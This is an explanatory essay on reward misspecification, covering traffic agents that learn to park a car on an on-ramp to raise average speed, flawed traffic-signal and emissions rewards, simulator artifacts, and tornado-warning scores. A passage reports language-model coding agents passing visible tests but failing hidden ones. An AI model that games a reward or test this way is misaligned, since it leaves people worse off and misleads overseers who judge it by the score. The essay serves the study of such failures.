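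They therefore tested other kinds of ability, including how precisely an agent could control a car. In the traffic simulation, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, then made the step smaller while keeping the network the same size. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant but the true reward fell. An engineer monitoring only the proxy would not have noticed that the finer controller left commuters worse off.

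Laidlaw and colleagues later repeated the on-ramp experiment with a network of four 512-unit layers. An agent that imitated human driving had a true reward of −2,280, while agents trained on the proxy alone had a median of −57,380 over five runs. This roughly 25-fold difference depends on the length of the simulation, because a car that never moves adds more commute time the longer the simulation runs. Agents trained directly on the true reward reached −930, much better than the imitation agent, so the failure came from the proxy reward rather than a lack of skill. Penalising agents for straying from human-like driving largely prevented the failure. Pan and colleagues also tried to automatically detect agents that exploit the proxy.

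### Average speed was a normal choice

Pan and colleagues deliberately chose flawed proxies, but average speed was already a standard traffic measure. Wu and colleagues describe it as typically important in operations and planning. A post on Robohub, a robotics website, about a set of Flow benchmark tasks listed average speed on the merge among "the metrics that genuinely affect congestion".

Average speed is a good measure of traffic flow on a closed loop. If N cars circulate on a loop of length L at an average speed v, then N × v / L cars pass any point per hour. Because N and L are fixed, a higher average speed always means a higher flow. On an open road, cars come and go, so the agent can also raise v by reducing N.

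In *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (2021), Cui, Macke and colleagues showed this in the same simulator a year before Pan and colleagues published. They explain that a car that slows down just after joining the road can prevent others from entering behind it. The cars already on the road then have space to speed up, and the average speed excludes the cars still waiting to enter.

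In the simulation, 2,000 cars an hour approached on the motorway, one in ten of them automated, and 200 human-driven cars an hour approached on the ramp. The researchers trained agents on different rewards and compared the results with human driving.

| Reward | Average speed (metres per second) | Cars entering per hour | Cars leaving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (simulated human drivers) | 7.3 | 1,725 | 1,558 |
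| Average speed | 19.3 | 1,408 | 1,379 |
| Number of cars leaving | 16.2 | 1,865 | 1,804 |

The agent rewarded for average speed produced the fastest traffic, but 11 per cent fewer cars got through than with human drivers. The agent rewarded for the number of cars leaving got 16 per cent more through, at a slightly lower speed. These agents had no car on the ramp that they could stop, so average speed failed as a reward in a different way from the one Pan and colleagues found.

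In another version of the experiment, each automated car's reward was the average speed of all traffic until it left the road, and zero afterwards. Cui and colleagues found that one automated car eventually stopped on the motorway and let the ramp traffic go past at full speed. Only 271 cars an hour got through. When the researchers added a bonus for leaving the road, the figure rose to 1,745.

A simple fix is to add a bonus for finishing the journey. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) does something similar for a single automated car, giving 30 per cent of the weight in its merging reward to whether the car has joined the motorway. Counting the cars that leave is a more general fix, but it treats every car alike, so an agent could still keep a few ramp drivers waiting if that let more motorway cars through. Cui and colleagues mention limiting the longest delay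 of any vehicle as another possible goal, which would protect those drivers.

Forbidding automated cars to stop would be a mistake, because stopping can improve traffic flow. In *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), automated cars at a simulated bottleneck stop near the merge point when the car behind in the next lane is also close to it and has a human driver. In heavy traffic, this let significantly more cars through than human driving did. Ramp meters, the traffic lights that briefly hold cars before they join a motorway, work similarly. Whether a stopped car is a failure depends on how long it waits and whether others gain enough to justify the wait.

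### A similar change in pandemic policy

In the pandemic simulation, the harm was more debatable. Each day, the agent could tighten, relax or keep the restrictions, which had five levels, on a population modelled on Austin, Texas. It received test results but not the true number of infections. One proxy reward included health and economic effects but left out the political downsides of restrictions.

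Pan and colleagues report that larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But the rules were strict when the public could see few signs of illness, which might have provoked unrest. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same problem in the same simulation, where the agent kept restrictions high even when infection rates were low.

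This counts as reward hacking only because the true reward includes political cost, which has the same weight as infections in the version Liu and colleagues used. A health official who cared less about politics might prefer the larger network's policy, but it is hard to think of any priorities that would justify leaving a commuter on a ramp forever.

### Two opposite correlations

Pan and colleagues checked whether their proxies were bad measures of the true reward. In most cases, the two had a strong positive correlation even when reward hacking occurred. The exception was average speed on the merge task, which correlated negatively with the true reward. Yet Laidlaw and colleagues report a positive correlation for average speed on the same task, and their definition of a reasonable proxy requires a positive correlation.

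The results are compatible because the researchers sampled different behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues sampled an agent that imitated the Intelligent Driver Model, so its cars merged as people do. Pan and colleagues sampled agents they had trained on the proxy reward rather than to drive like people, once when less than 1 per cent of training was complete and again when the proxy reward was highest.

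Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two rewards for one action in one situation at a time, while Pan and colleagues ran each agent for 30 episodes and compared the rewards for whole episodes.

The choice of unit alone can reverse the sign. In this invented example, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is minus the number of cars held up. Each episode has one busy moment and one quiet moment.

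| What happens on the ramp | Busy moment (speed, true reward) | Quiet moment (speed, true reward) | Episode average (speed, true reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car merges at once | 14, −6 | 22, −2 | 18, −4 |
| Car waits, then merges | 16, −8 | 24, −4 | 20, −6 |
| Car never merges | 18, −10 | 26, −6 | 22, −8 |

Within every episode, traffic is faster when fewer cars are held up. Across the six moments, the correlation is about 0.48. But average speed is highest in the episodes where the ramp car waits longest, so the correlation across the three episodes is −1. If the drivers always merged immediately, only the first row would occur, and the correlation would be positive.

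The two teams studied different behaviour and used different units, so their results do not show which difference mattered more. The positive correlation covers only ordinary driving, so it gives no information about a car that stops on the ramp indefinitely. The negative correlation comes from agents that might stop there, so it is a better warning, but a designer can measure it only once training has begun and with access to the true reward.

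There is still no agreed figure for the strength of the correlation. Liu and colleagues assumed a value of 0.3 when they trained agents on this task in 2026. They knew of no principled way to choose, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result.

### What the simulator leaves out

The formula for the human drivers has no term for impatience, so a simulated driver stuck behind a stopped car will wait forever. On a real ramp, people would sound their horns, squeeze past on the shoulder or call the police, and the passengers in the automated car would complain or try to take over. The simulator also enforces safe driving limits, so it does not show the danger of a stationary car where others are accelerating. Because cars that have not yet entered the simulated road are not counted in the average speed, a queue stretching back into the surrounding streets would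 not affect the reward.

Because of these omissions, the behaviour in the experiment is less likely to last on a real road, where somebody would notice a permanently blocked ramp within minutes. Milder versions are more likely to last. If an agent made every ramp car wait an extra twenty seconds, the motorway's average speed would improve, and each driver might take the delay for caution. To tell this apart from a useful ramp meter, the operator would have to measure waiting times on the ramp, which the proxy leaves out.

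### Whether larger models would do the same

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as models grew, unless developers took countermeasures. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) similarly argues that more capable agents are better at finding subtle flaws in their rewards.

Some recent measurements on language models show the opposite trend. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, then checked their programs with hidden tests. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden results was smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest had one. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that larger models hacked less, although a 32-billion-parameter model still hacked when given a poor reward.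 A better reward cut its hacking rate to 11.9 per cent.

These models may do better partly because they have more information about what people want. *SpecBench* attributes the improvement partly to stronger models being better at working out the intention behind the specification and the tests. A traffic agent like the one Pan and colleagues trained has no specification to interpret. It receives six numbers per car and a reward, and nothing in them indicates that a driver on a ramp is trying to get home. Since more capacity can help such an agent find a loophole without helping it recognise the loophole as one, purpose-built controllers should still show the size effect.

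These controllers can be small by current standards. The network that Laidlaw and colleagues used has roughly 800,000 connections between its hidden layers. An even smaller network might avoid the problem, as it did on the merge, but a designer can't tell how small it must be without measuring the true reward.

A language model controlling the cars would be harder to predict. It might have learned from its earlier training that cities don't want a permanently blocked ramp, but further training on average speed would still reward it for blocking one. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares closely related language models to test whether reinforcement learning itself increases hacking or the two merely appear together in more capable models. The on-ramp task would be useful for testing the same question because researchers already know the loophole and how to measure the harm.

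## Traffic signals: what queue, delay, speed and pressure rewards leave out

A traffic signal always keeps somebody waiting, so its reward has to give some weight to each person's wait. The common rewards set these weights implicitly, through which quantities they include. At one simulated junction, drivers waited six to eight seconds on average under two ordinary rewards, but pedestrians waited about 15 seconds under one and 14 minutes under the other.

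### What each reward counts

The pressure formula below follows *DQN Control Solution for KDD Cup 2021 City Brain Challenge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The other formulas follow *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020). N is the number of cars approaching the junction.

| Reward | Formula | What it leaves out |
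|---|---|---|
| Queue length | −(stopped cars, added over all lanes) | How long each car has stood there; cars that crawl |
| Waiting time | −(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N), where w is a car's time at a standstill | Cars that crawl |
| Delay | −(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N), where a car at speed v adds 1 − v/v_limit to its d every second | Which drivers bear the delay |
| Change in delay | (delay before) − (delay after) | Delay that stays the same |
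| Average speed | (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / (N × v_limit) | How long a stopped car has been there |
| Pressure | −(absolute difference between cars on the roads in and cars on the roads out) | Queues that equally busy exits cancel out |
| Throughput | Cars that crossed since the last decision | Everybody still waiting |

These rewards leave out pedestrians unless the designer adds a term for them, and few designers do. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 papers on agents that control several junctions and found only two that included pedestrians in the reward. The most common reward was queue length alone.

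Researchers also define waiting time differently. Wei and colleagues point out that some measure it from when a car last moved, and others from when it entered the road network. Under the first definition, a car that has queued for four minutes and then rolls forward one place has a waiting time of zero. An agent could reduce its penalty by giving short green lights that let every car creep forward.

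Pressure measures the imbalance between cars on the roads into a junction and cars on the roads out. If 20 cars are queueing on the way in and 20 are on the exits, pressure is zero, as it is at an empty junction. That makes sense if the exits are full, because a green light would help nobody, but pressure also counts exit traffic that is moving freely. Chen and colleagues found that pressure alone performed relatively poorly on a city-sized network and did better when combined with delay and queue length.

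Pressure also omits cars that are about to arrive. *FutureLight* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two cars waiting on the north–south road and one on the east–west road. An agent trained on pressure gives the north–south road the green light, even if four more cars will reach the east–west road within 30 seconds and the green should go there instead.

Rewarding change looks very different from rewarding the level, but the two are closely related. Let Q₀, Q₁, Q₂ and so on be the queue at successive decisions, and γ the discount factor. Over a long episode, the discounted rewards for reducing the queue add up to

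(Q₀ − Q₁) + γ(Q₁ − Q₂) + γ²(Q₂ − Q₃) + … = Q₀ − (1 − γ)(Q₁ + γQ₂ + γ²Q₃ + …)

The agent cannot change Q₀, and the last bracket is the discounted sum of the queues. Rewarding a reduction in the queue therefore ranks policies in the same order as penalising its length, and the same algebra works for delay. If agents trained on the two rewards behave differently, the cause is how well they learn, since the two objectives are equivalent.

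### When a short queue means a short journey

In their survey, Wei and colleagues state that minimising queue length is equivalent to minimising total travel time. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, give the proof, which comes down to counting the same seconds in two ways. If one car waits four seconds and another waits six, the queue is two cars long for four seconds and one car long for two. Adding up the queue every second gives 10, which is also the total waiting time. Therefore

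average travel time = W/N + l/μ

where W is the queue length added up over every second, N is the number of cars, l is the length of the road and μ is the speed of an unobstructed car. The signal cannot change l/μ, so the smallest W gives the shortest average journey.

The proof sets the discount factor to 1, so that a queue counts equally whenever it occurs. In practice, agents discount future queues. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues trained agents with a factor of 0.8, which reduces the weight of a queue ten decisions ahead to 11 per cent. Such an agent may shorten the current queue slightly and accept a much longer one a few minutes later.

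The proof also follows a fixed group of cars until the last one has passed, and how long that takes depends on the policy. Suppose one policy clears the cars in 100 seconds with an average queue of 10, while another takes 150 seconds with an average queue of 8. The cars wait 1,000 seconds in total under the first policy and 1,200 under the second, even though the second has the shorter average queue. A designer must therefore add up the queue over the whole period, because the average can favour the policy with the longer total wait.

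Cars in the proof are either stationary or moving at full speed. Real drivers also lose time while braking, accelerating and crawling, and a queue count leaves out that time. Chen and colleagues count a car as queueing only below 0.3 metres per second, far slower than walking pace.

Finally, the reward has to include every stopped car, and designers often leave some out. Chen and colleagues got their best results by counting only cars within 100 metres of the junction, on a network with roads from 37 metres to more than four kilometres long. Once a queue fills those 100 metres, further growth doesn't change the reward. *Robust Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Regional Traffic Signal Control Under Demand Fluctuations* (2025) describes a reward that instead ignores short queues. It penalises a road only when the queue passes a threshold, so two or three cars waiting on a side street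 may not affect the reward.

The queue reward works well under conditions close to those of the proof. Zheng and colleagues simulated a steady flow of 550 cars per lane per hour, for which a textbook formula gives the best signal timing. An agent trained on queue length almost matched that formula, with an average travel time of 31.7 seconds. The average was 105.6 seconds with an otherwise identical agent trained on delay.

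Even if queue lengths matched travel time perfectly, they would reflect only the total, which is the same whether a hundred drivers each wait one second or one driver waits a hundred seconds.

### One car on a side street

Suppose one car has already waited 60 seconds on a side street. On the main road, a car will arrive every three seconds for another 40 seconds, and then the road will be clear. Letting the side-street car out stops the main road for 15 seconds: five to change the lights, five of green for the side street and five to change back. If cars can stop and start instantly, five main-road cars will wait 15, 12, 9, 6 and 3 seconds.

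| | Serve the car now | Wait for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Final wait of the side-street car | 65 seconds | 105 seconds |
| Further waiting, all cars | 5 + 45 = 50 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Square of the total queue, added up every second | 184 | 45 |
| Squares of each car's final wait, added up | 4,720 | 11,025 |

If a signal makes a side-street driver wait another 40 seconds for a gap in traffic, five other people avoid an average wait of nine seconds each. A queue-length reward favours this because it saves five seconds overall.

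Squaring each car's wait reverses the decision, because one wait of 105 seconds then adds more to the penalty than several short ones. The agent can receive this penalty each second as it builds up. A car that has waited w seconds adds 2w + 1 in the next second, so the side-street car adds 1 when it arrives and 121 after a minute.

Squaring the total queue has the opposite effect. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues tested this reward, which penalises many cars stopping at the same moment, however briefly. In the example, the penalty for serving the side street is about four times the penalty for waiting. The two formulas differ only in whether the designer squares before or after adding, but that order changes which people the reward protects.

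An agent rewarded for keeping queues short can leave a single car waiting indefinitely on a side street while traffic on the main road is steady. If the agent is penalized 1 point per queued car each second and discounts by 0.99 per second, a car that never moves adds a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Stopping a main road near capacity for 15 seconds can create a queue that takes minutes to clear and adds a larger penalty. Unless other cars join the one on the side street, the agent has no more reason to let it go after an hour than after a minute. If the reward instead penalizes the square of each car's waiting time, the penalty for ignoring the car grows until it exceeds the penalty for interrupting the main road.

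Another remedy is a penalty for long side-street queues. Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2024), in *Adaptive Transit Signal Priority Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Connected Vehicles*, trained an agent on average delay and subtracted a large number from the reward whenever a side-street queue passed a threshold. In simulation, side-street drivers waited less than under a conventional controller, but drivers turning left from the main road, about a tenth of its traffic, fared worse. The penalty didn't cover them, and the agent favoured the much larger flow going straight on. The penalty may not have helped the side street much, since training without it was slower but produced a similar network.

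### Seven rewards at a junction in Manchester

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the junctions, traffic and algorithms all differ. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues therefore changed only the reward. They modelled a real four-arm junction in Greater Manchester in SUMO and matched the traffic to three and a half months of camera data. For each reward they trained ten agents, kept the best and ran it 100 times at each of three traffic levels. These are some of the average waits per vehicle, in seconds:

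| Reward | 1,714 vehicles an hour | 2,117 vehicles an hour | 2,400 vehicles an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 6.2 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Queue length | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Delay | 6.8 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Change in delay | 8.3 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| Waiting time | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Change in waiting time | 7.2 | 16.6 | 29.2 |
| Throughput | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| Conventional controller | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |

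The most surprising result is that agents trained to reduce waiting time, the same measure the researchers used to judge them, left drivers waiting 11 seconds longer in heavy traffic than agents trained on average speed. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest two reasons. Waiting time carries over information from earlier moments, which makes it harder to connect with the latest decision. It also doesn't penalise crawling, whereas average speed falls as soon as traffic slows down.

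The two rewards based on change also did worse than the matching rewards based on level, although algebraically both kinds reward nearly the same behaviour. A poor result from a trained agent is therefore weak evidence that its reward is misspecified.

Average speed worked much better as a reward here than on the motorway on-ramp, where it led an agent to park a car. The side roads in Manchester carry significant traffic, so holding that traffic back would lower the average. A junction with a very quiet side street would be more like the on-ramp. The published waits are averages over all vehicles, so they don't show whether drivers on any one road waited longer as a result.

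### Adding pedestrians

Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, repeated the comparison with pedestrians at the same junction. The agent could now choose a stage that stops all vehicles and lets people cross. It knew whether somebody had pressed the button, but not how many people were waiting. Each reward had the form

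reward = a × (vehicle reward) + b × (pedestrian reward), with a + b = 1

| Reward | Vehicle wait, normal traffic (seconds) | Pedestrian wait, normal traffic | Pedestrian wait, heaviest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, with a term for people waiting | 7.9 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Queue length | 7.9 | 16.5 | 17.9 |
| Waiting time, equal weights | 7.8 | 41.1 | 228.5 |
| Delay, equal weights | 6.4 | 849.5 | 849.5 |
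| Delay, 95 per cent weight on pedestrians | 7.9 | 26.2 | 47.3 |
| Conventional controller | 10.6 | 38.4 | 56.3 |

The delay reward with equal weights produced the shortest vehicle waits, so anyone who looked only at vehicles would have chosen it. But Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton report that agents of this kind rarely if ever served pedestrians. This is the same problem as with side streets, except that a pedestrian stage interrupts traffic from every direction.

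Equal weights do not make two quantities equally important if one is usually much larger. Giving pedestrians 95 per cent of the weight cut their waits to 26 seconds in normal traffic. With the throughput reward, however, the same change raised pedestrian waits from 24 to 101 seconds. A city would have to tune the weights again for each reward and probably for each junction.

The average-speed reward needed no tuning, partly because its vehicle and pedestrian terms both lie between 0 and 1. The pedestrian term is capped, so once enough people are waiting, another arrival doesn't change the reward. The cap caused no visible harm in these tests, but it could at a crossing outside a stadium.

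Both Manchester papers report that agents from this work later controlled real traffic at the junction. This contradicts the 2021 claim that no such agent had yet run a real traffic light. All the waits in the tables come from simulation.

### Training on emissions directly

Rewarding a traffic signal agent for low emissions can leave CO2 emissions higher than rewarding it for average speed. *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control* (Schumacher, Adriano and Giese, 2023) reports this result for a simulated junction with two green phases. The agent rewarded for low emissions reduced them during the first episode, but then stopped improving.

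To find out why, Schumacher and colleagues compared each agent's episode score with the CO2 emitted in the same episode. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is −1 if the higher-scoring episode in every pair has lower emissions and +1 if it has higher emissions. A useful reward should therefore have a correlation close to −1.

| Reward | Correlation with emissions | Did the agent come close to the best known score? |
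|---|---|---|
| Low emissions | −1.00 | No |
| Short queues and little braking | −0.89 | Yes |
| Average speed | −0.83 | Yes |
| Short queues | −0.36 | No |
| Little braking | +0.51 | Yes |

The two columns correspond to two properties. A reward is expressive if a higher score goes with a better outcome. Schumacher and colleagues required a correlation of −0.30 or lower. A reward is informative if training on it brings the agent close to the best score available:

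|R_reached − R_best| < δ

Here R_reached is the score at which training settles, R_best is the highest score any of their agents achieved on that reward, and δ is a tolerance the researchers chose.

The emissions reward is perfectly expressive because it measures the goal itself, but it is not informative, because the agent could not learn a good policy from it. Like journey time, CO2 depends on many things the signal does not control, so the effect of a single decision is hard to detect. Schumacher and colleagues also suggest that the agent settled too early on what it had learned from its first episode.

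When the agent was rewarded for reducing braking, it learned to do so, but emissions rose. This is probably because a car standing at a red light does not brake, but its engine keeps running.

The two failures need different remedies. More training on an inexpressive reward makes the outcome worse, so the designer has to change the reward. If the reward is faithful but hard to learn from, a different algorithm might be enough. Replacing that reward with a proxy produces a better agent now, but the proxy may fail later.

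Schumacher and colleagues found no rule for choosing a good combination of rewards. Queue length and braking each failed alone but worked well together, with equal weights giving the lowest emissions. Speed worked alone, but combining it with more than a very small weight on queue length spoiled the result.

The study used one junction and one learning algorithm, and Schumacher and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. The correlations also cover only behaviour that the agents tried during training. As with the triangle, a reward can match the goal for most of a training run and then diverge from it. The test for informativeness is also weak when every agent does badly on a reward, because the best known score is then low and easy to reach.

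### Comparisons from 2026

Newer experiments have not produced an agreed ranking. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (Mundane, Manoharan and Singh, 2026) compared four rewards at a simulated junction, training three times with each. Rewarding a fall in waiting time produced the shortest waits, at 4.4 seconds, although the same kind of reward was among the worst in Manchester. The paper's proposed reward, average momentum, got the most cars through and produced the least CO2. It is the same as average speed when all vehicles have equal mass.

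With realistic masses, this reward favours heavy vehicles. A 12,000-kilogram bus, full or empty, counts as much as eight cars or sixty motorcycles travelling at the same speed. Heavy vehicles burn a lot of fuel when they stop and start, so the weighting makes sense for reducing emissions, but it is hard to defend as a way of dividing waiting time among people.

Zhang, Nassir and colleagues instead use a reward that penalises the number of delayed travellers, including pedestrians, bus and tram passengers, and everyone in each car. A full tram therefore takes priority over a single driver. In simulations of seven traffic scenarios in Melbourne, this approach delayed fewer people than other methods. It does less for a lone driver on a side street, who still counts as one person against everyone on the main road.

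Hand-chosen weights remain common. *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) gives waiting time a weight of −0.7, speed 0.2 and fuel −0.1. The waiting term stops growing at 200 seconds, so longer waits add no further penalty. The paper describes 50 millilitres as the typical maximum for fuel, but its formula divides by 100, which halves the effective weight on fuel. Such a slip is easy to miss because training still produces a policy.

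In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, Alsaqabi (2026) removed terms from a reward to show what each one contributes, using real traffic counts in a simulation of a junction in Kuwait. The full reward adds points for cars that get through and subtracts them for queues and waiting time.

| Reward | Average delay (seconds per vehicle) |
|---|---|
| Throughput, queue and waiting time | 27.8 |
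| Without waiting time | 30.7 |
| Without queue | 32.7 |
| Throughput only | 76.6 |
| Fixed-time signal, for comparison | 49.1 |

The throughput-only agent did much worse than a signal that follows a fixed timetable. Another of Alsaqabi's results helps explain why. Over a simulated day, a fixed-time signal, a conventional adaptive signal and the fully trained agent each served between 36,223 and 36,228 cars, although average delay ranged from 27 to 51 seconds. Nearly every car gets through eventually, so counting cars over a day hardly distinguishes a good policy from a bad one. Throughput worked well as a reward on the motorway merge, where the agent could affect how many cars entered the road.

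Alsaqabi's design also protects side streets independently of the reward. The phases follow a fixed order, and each green lasts between 15 and 60 seconds, so every movement gets a turn. The Manchester agents could extend a green indefinitely. A fixed order is somewhat less flexible, but it limits how long anyone can be kept waiting because of a badly chosen reward.

### When the episode score is wrong

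A reward can be sound and the evaluation still misleading, because of how the researchers calculate the score. Mundane and colleagues report results that look contradictory:

| Reward | Average travel time (seconds) | Average waiting time (seconds) | Cars completed | Average queue (cars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 22.6 | 320.1 | 381 | 79.8 |
| Queue length | 49.5 | 9.3 | 654 | 13.6 |
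| Change in waiting time | 47.8 | 4.4 | 656 | 13.6 |
| Momentum | 41.9 | 16.7 | 664 | 13.0 |

The agent trained on waiting time has the shortest average trip, at 23 seconds, and by far the longest average wait, at 320 seconds. A car can't wait longer than its trip lasts, so the two averages probably cover different cars. Most likely, travel time includes only completed trips, which would leave out the cars that remained stuck.

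It is easy to leave stuck vehicles out of the average travel time in SUMO, because its standard trip records cover only vehicles that have arrived, unless the user asks for unfinished trips as well. If, for example, 60 cars finish in 20 seconds each and 40 have been stuck for 500 seconds, the average over completed trips is 20 seconds, while the average over all the cars is already 212 seconds and still rising.

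A better measure divides the waiting time of all cars by the number that got through, as Alsaqabi does. Stranded cars then worsen the score both by adding waiting time and by reducing the number that got through. Alsaqabi also reports throughput separately, to check that the agent did not reduce delay by letting fewer cars get through.

On the motorway merge, average speed ignored cars still waiting to enter. Queue counts also miss waiting cars, because SUMO holds new cars outside the network when an entry road is full. The average queue of 79.8 cars in the table was the same in every training run to one decimal place, which suggests that the roads were full and more cars were waiting to enter. Once the roads are full, the measured queue stays constant however bad the congestion becomes.

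SUMO can also hide the queues that an agent neglects. To stop one blocked vehicle from jamming a whole simulation, it removes any car that has stood still for too long, by default 300 seconds, and puts it back further along its route. If an agent never gives a side street a green light, this can shorten the queue there and even let those cars complete their trips. Unless researchers switch the feature off or report how often it was used, the agent may get credit for cars that the simulator moved.

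Ending a simulation can also make a failure look smaller than it is. In Manchester, the average pedestrian wait under the delay reward was 849.5 seconds at all three traffic levels. Each simulation lasted 1,800 seconds, so people who arrived at a steady rate and never got a green light would have waited 900 seconds on average by the end. The simulation's length probably determined the figure, and a longer run would have given a longer wait. The crossing came close to never giving pedestrians a green light, but a reader could easily take the figure to mean that it was only very slow.

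Some competitions end a run when traffic gets bad enough. In the 2021 contest that Chen and colleagues entered, the organisers checked an index of average delay every 20 seconds, stopped the run once it reached 1.40, and scored each entry by the number of vehicles served by then. A set of hand-written rules and a trained neural network both scored exactly 313,035, probably because they crossed the limit at the same check. This score rewards postponing congestion but doesn't measure how long the remaining queue would take to clear.

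Published averages for real junctions, as well as simulated ones, can leave out drivers who are still in the queue or beyond the last detector, including at junctions in Beijing where AI already times the signals.

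## Public warnings: accuracy scores and harm prevented

Changing a traffic signal changes the queues that its reward measures, but a tornado warning doesn't affect the tornado. A forecaster therefore can't earn a better score by changing the weather, though some other kinds of forecast do change the event they predict. The public wants fewer people hurt, but the usual scores for warnings count correct forecasts, so they can still favour a forecaster who prevents less harm.

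### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the combined results for three months:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
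| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley scored himself by the percentage of correct forecasts, which was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803 = 96.6 per cent. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time, without studying the weather, would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2 per cent.

An agent trained on this score would therefore do well by never warning anybody. The score is wrongly weighted because it counts a missed tornado and a false alarm as one error each. The Signal Service later adopted something close to this policy. According to NOAA, which now includes the National Weather Service, the Signal Service banned the word "tornado" from official forecasts, partly because its observing network was limited and partly because it feared mass panic.

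Forecasters now use more specific measures:

- The hit rate, or probability of detection, is the share of tornadoes that had a warning. Finley's was 28/51, or 55 per cent.
- The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Finley's was 72/100, or 72 per cent.
- Lead time is the number of minutes between the warning and the tornado touching down.

Hit rate, false alarm ratio and lead time are each easy to improve at the expense of another. A forecaster who warned every district every day would have a perfect hit rate and, in Finley's data, a false alarm ratio of 98 per cent. A forecaster who waited for a confirmed funnel cloud would have almost no false alarms but also almost no lead time. Warning earlier gives people longer to take shelter, but the forecaster has to decide on weaker evidence.

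The logician C. S. Peirce proposed a score that is harder to cheat. It is the hit rate minus the share of tornado-free cases in which the forecaster issued a warning. Finley scores 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.52, while always warning and never warning both score zero. As Murphy notes, Peirce also gave a formula for the average profit from a forecast, possibly the first mathematical treatment of what a weather forecast is worth.

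### When a warning is worth issuing

Suppose taking shelter costs C whether or not a tornado comes, and avoids a loss of L if it does. If the probability of a tornado is p, a warning costs C and staying silent costs p × L on average. The forecaster should therefore warn when

p × L > C, which is the same as p > C/L.

Under the cost-loss rule, if sheltering costs 1 and avoids a loss of 50, a forecaster should warn whenever the probability of a tornado is above 2 per cent. A forecaster who wants the highest accuracy should warn only when the probability is above 50 per cent. Between 2 and 50 per cent, that forecaster withholds warnings that would reduce the expected loss.

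Finley's warnings came true 28 per cent of the time, so most of them were probably in that range. With the same costs, and assuming that everybody acts on a warning, his forecasts would have cost 100 × 1 for sheltering plus 23 × 50 for the missed tornadoes, or 1,250. Never warning would have cost 51 × 50 = 2,550, even though it would have been more accurate.

An invented example shows how the measures change with the threshold. A forecaster looks at 1,260 storms. Ten have a 60 per cent chance of producing a tornado, 50 have a 20 per cent chance, 200 have a 5 per cent chance, and 1,000 have a 0.2 per cent chance. On average, these storms produce 28 tornadoes.

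| Policy | Accuracy | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 97.8% | 0% | – | 1,400 |
| Warn at 60% | 97.9% | 21% | 40% | 1,110 |
| Warn at 20% or more | 95.6% | 57% | 73% | 660 |
| Warn at 5% or more | 81.3% | 93% | 90% | 360 |
| Always warn | 2.2% | 100% | 98% | 1,260 |

The forecaster has the same skill and the same information about each storm in every row. The policy that costs least has a false alarm ratio of 90 per cent, so anyone who chose a policy by its false alarm ratio or accuracy would pick one that costs more.

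Even Peirce's score suits only some users. When the probability of a tornado is p, an extra warning raises the hit rate in proportion to p/s and the term subtracted from it in proportion to (1 − p)/(1 − s), where s is how often tornadoes occur overall. Maximising the score therefore means warning whenever p is greater than s, which was 1.8 per cent for Finley. This is close to the right threshold for a user with a cost of 1 and a loss of 50. For a factory that loses a day's production each time it shuts down, the right threshold could be much higher.

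The cost-loss rule also treats each warning separately. A warning may make people less willing to act on the next one, or use up part of a limited supply. If this further cost is D, the threshold rises to (C + D)/L. With D equal to 1, the threshold doubles from 2 to 4 per cent. How much false alarms matter depends largely on D, which is hard to measure.

### What US forecasters gave up to reduce false alarms

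The National Weather Service publishes targets for hit rate, false alarm ratio and lead time. Its record covers real warnings issued by human forecasters. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) tracks these measures from 1986 to 2016.

The share of tornadoes with a warning before touchdown rose from 26 per cent in 1986 to 70 per cent in 2011. It then fell, and was about 50 per cent from 2013 to 2016. For tornadoes with an advance warning, the average lead time fell from 18.8 minutes before 2012 to 15.6 minutes afterwards. The false alarm ratio also fell.

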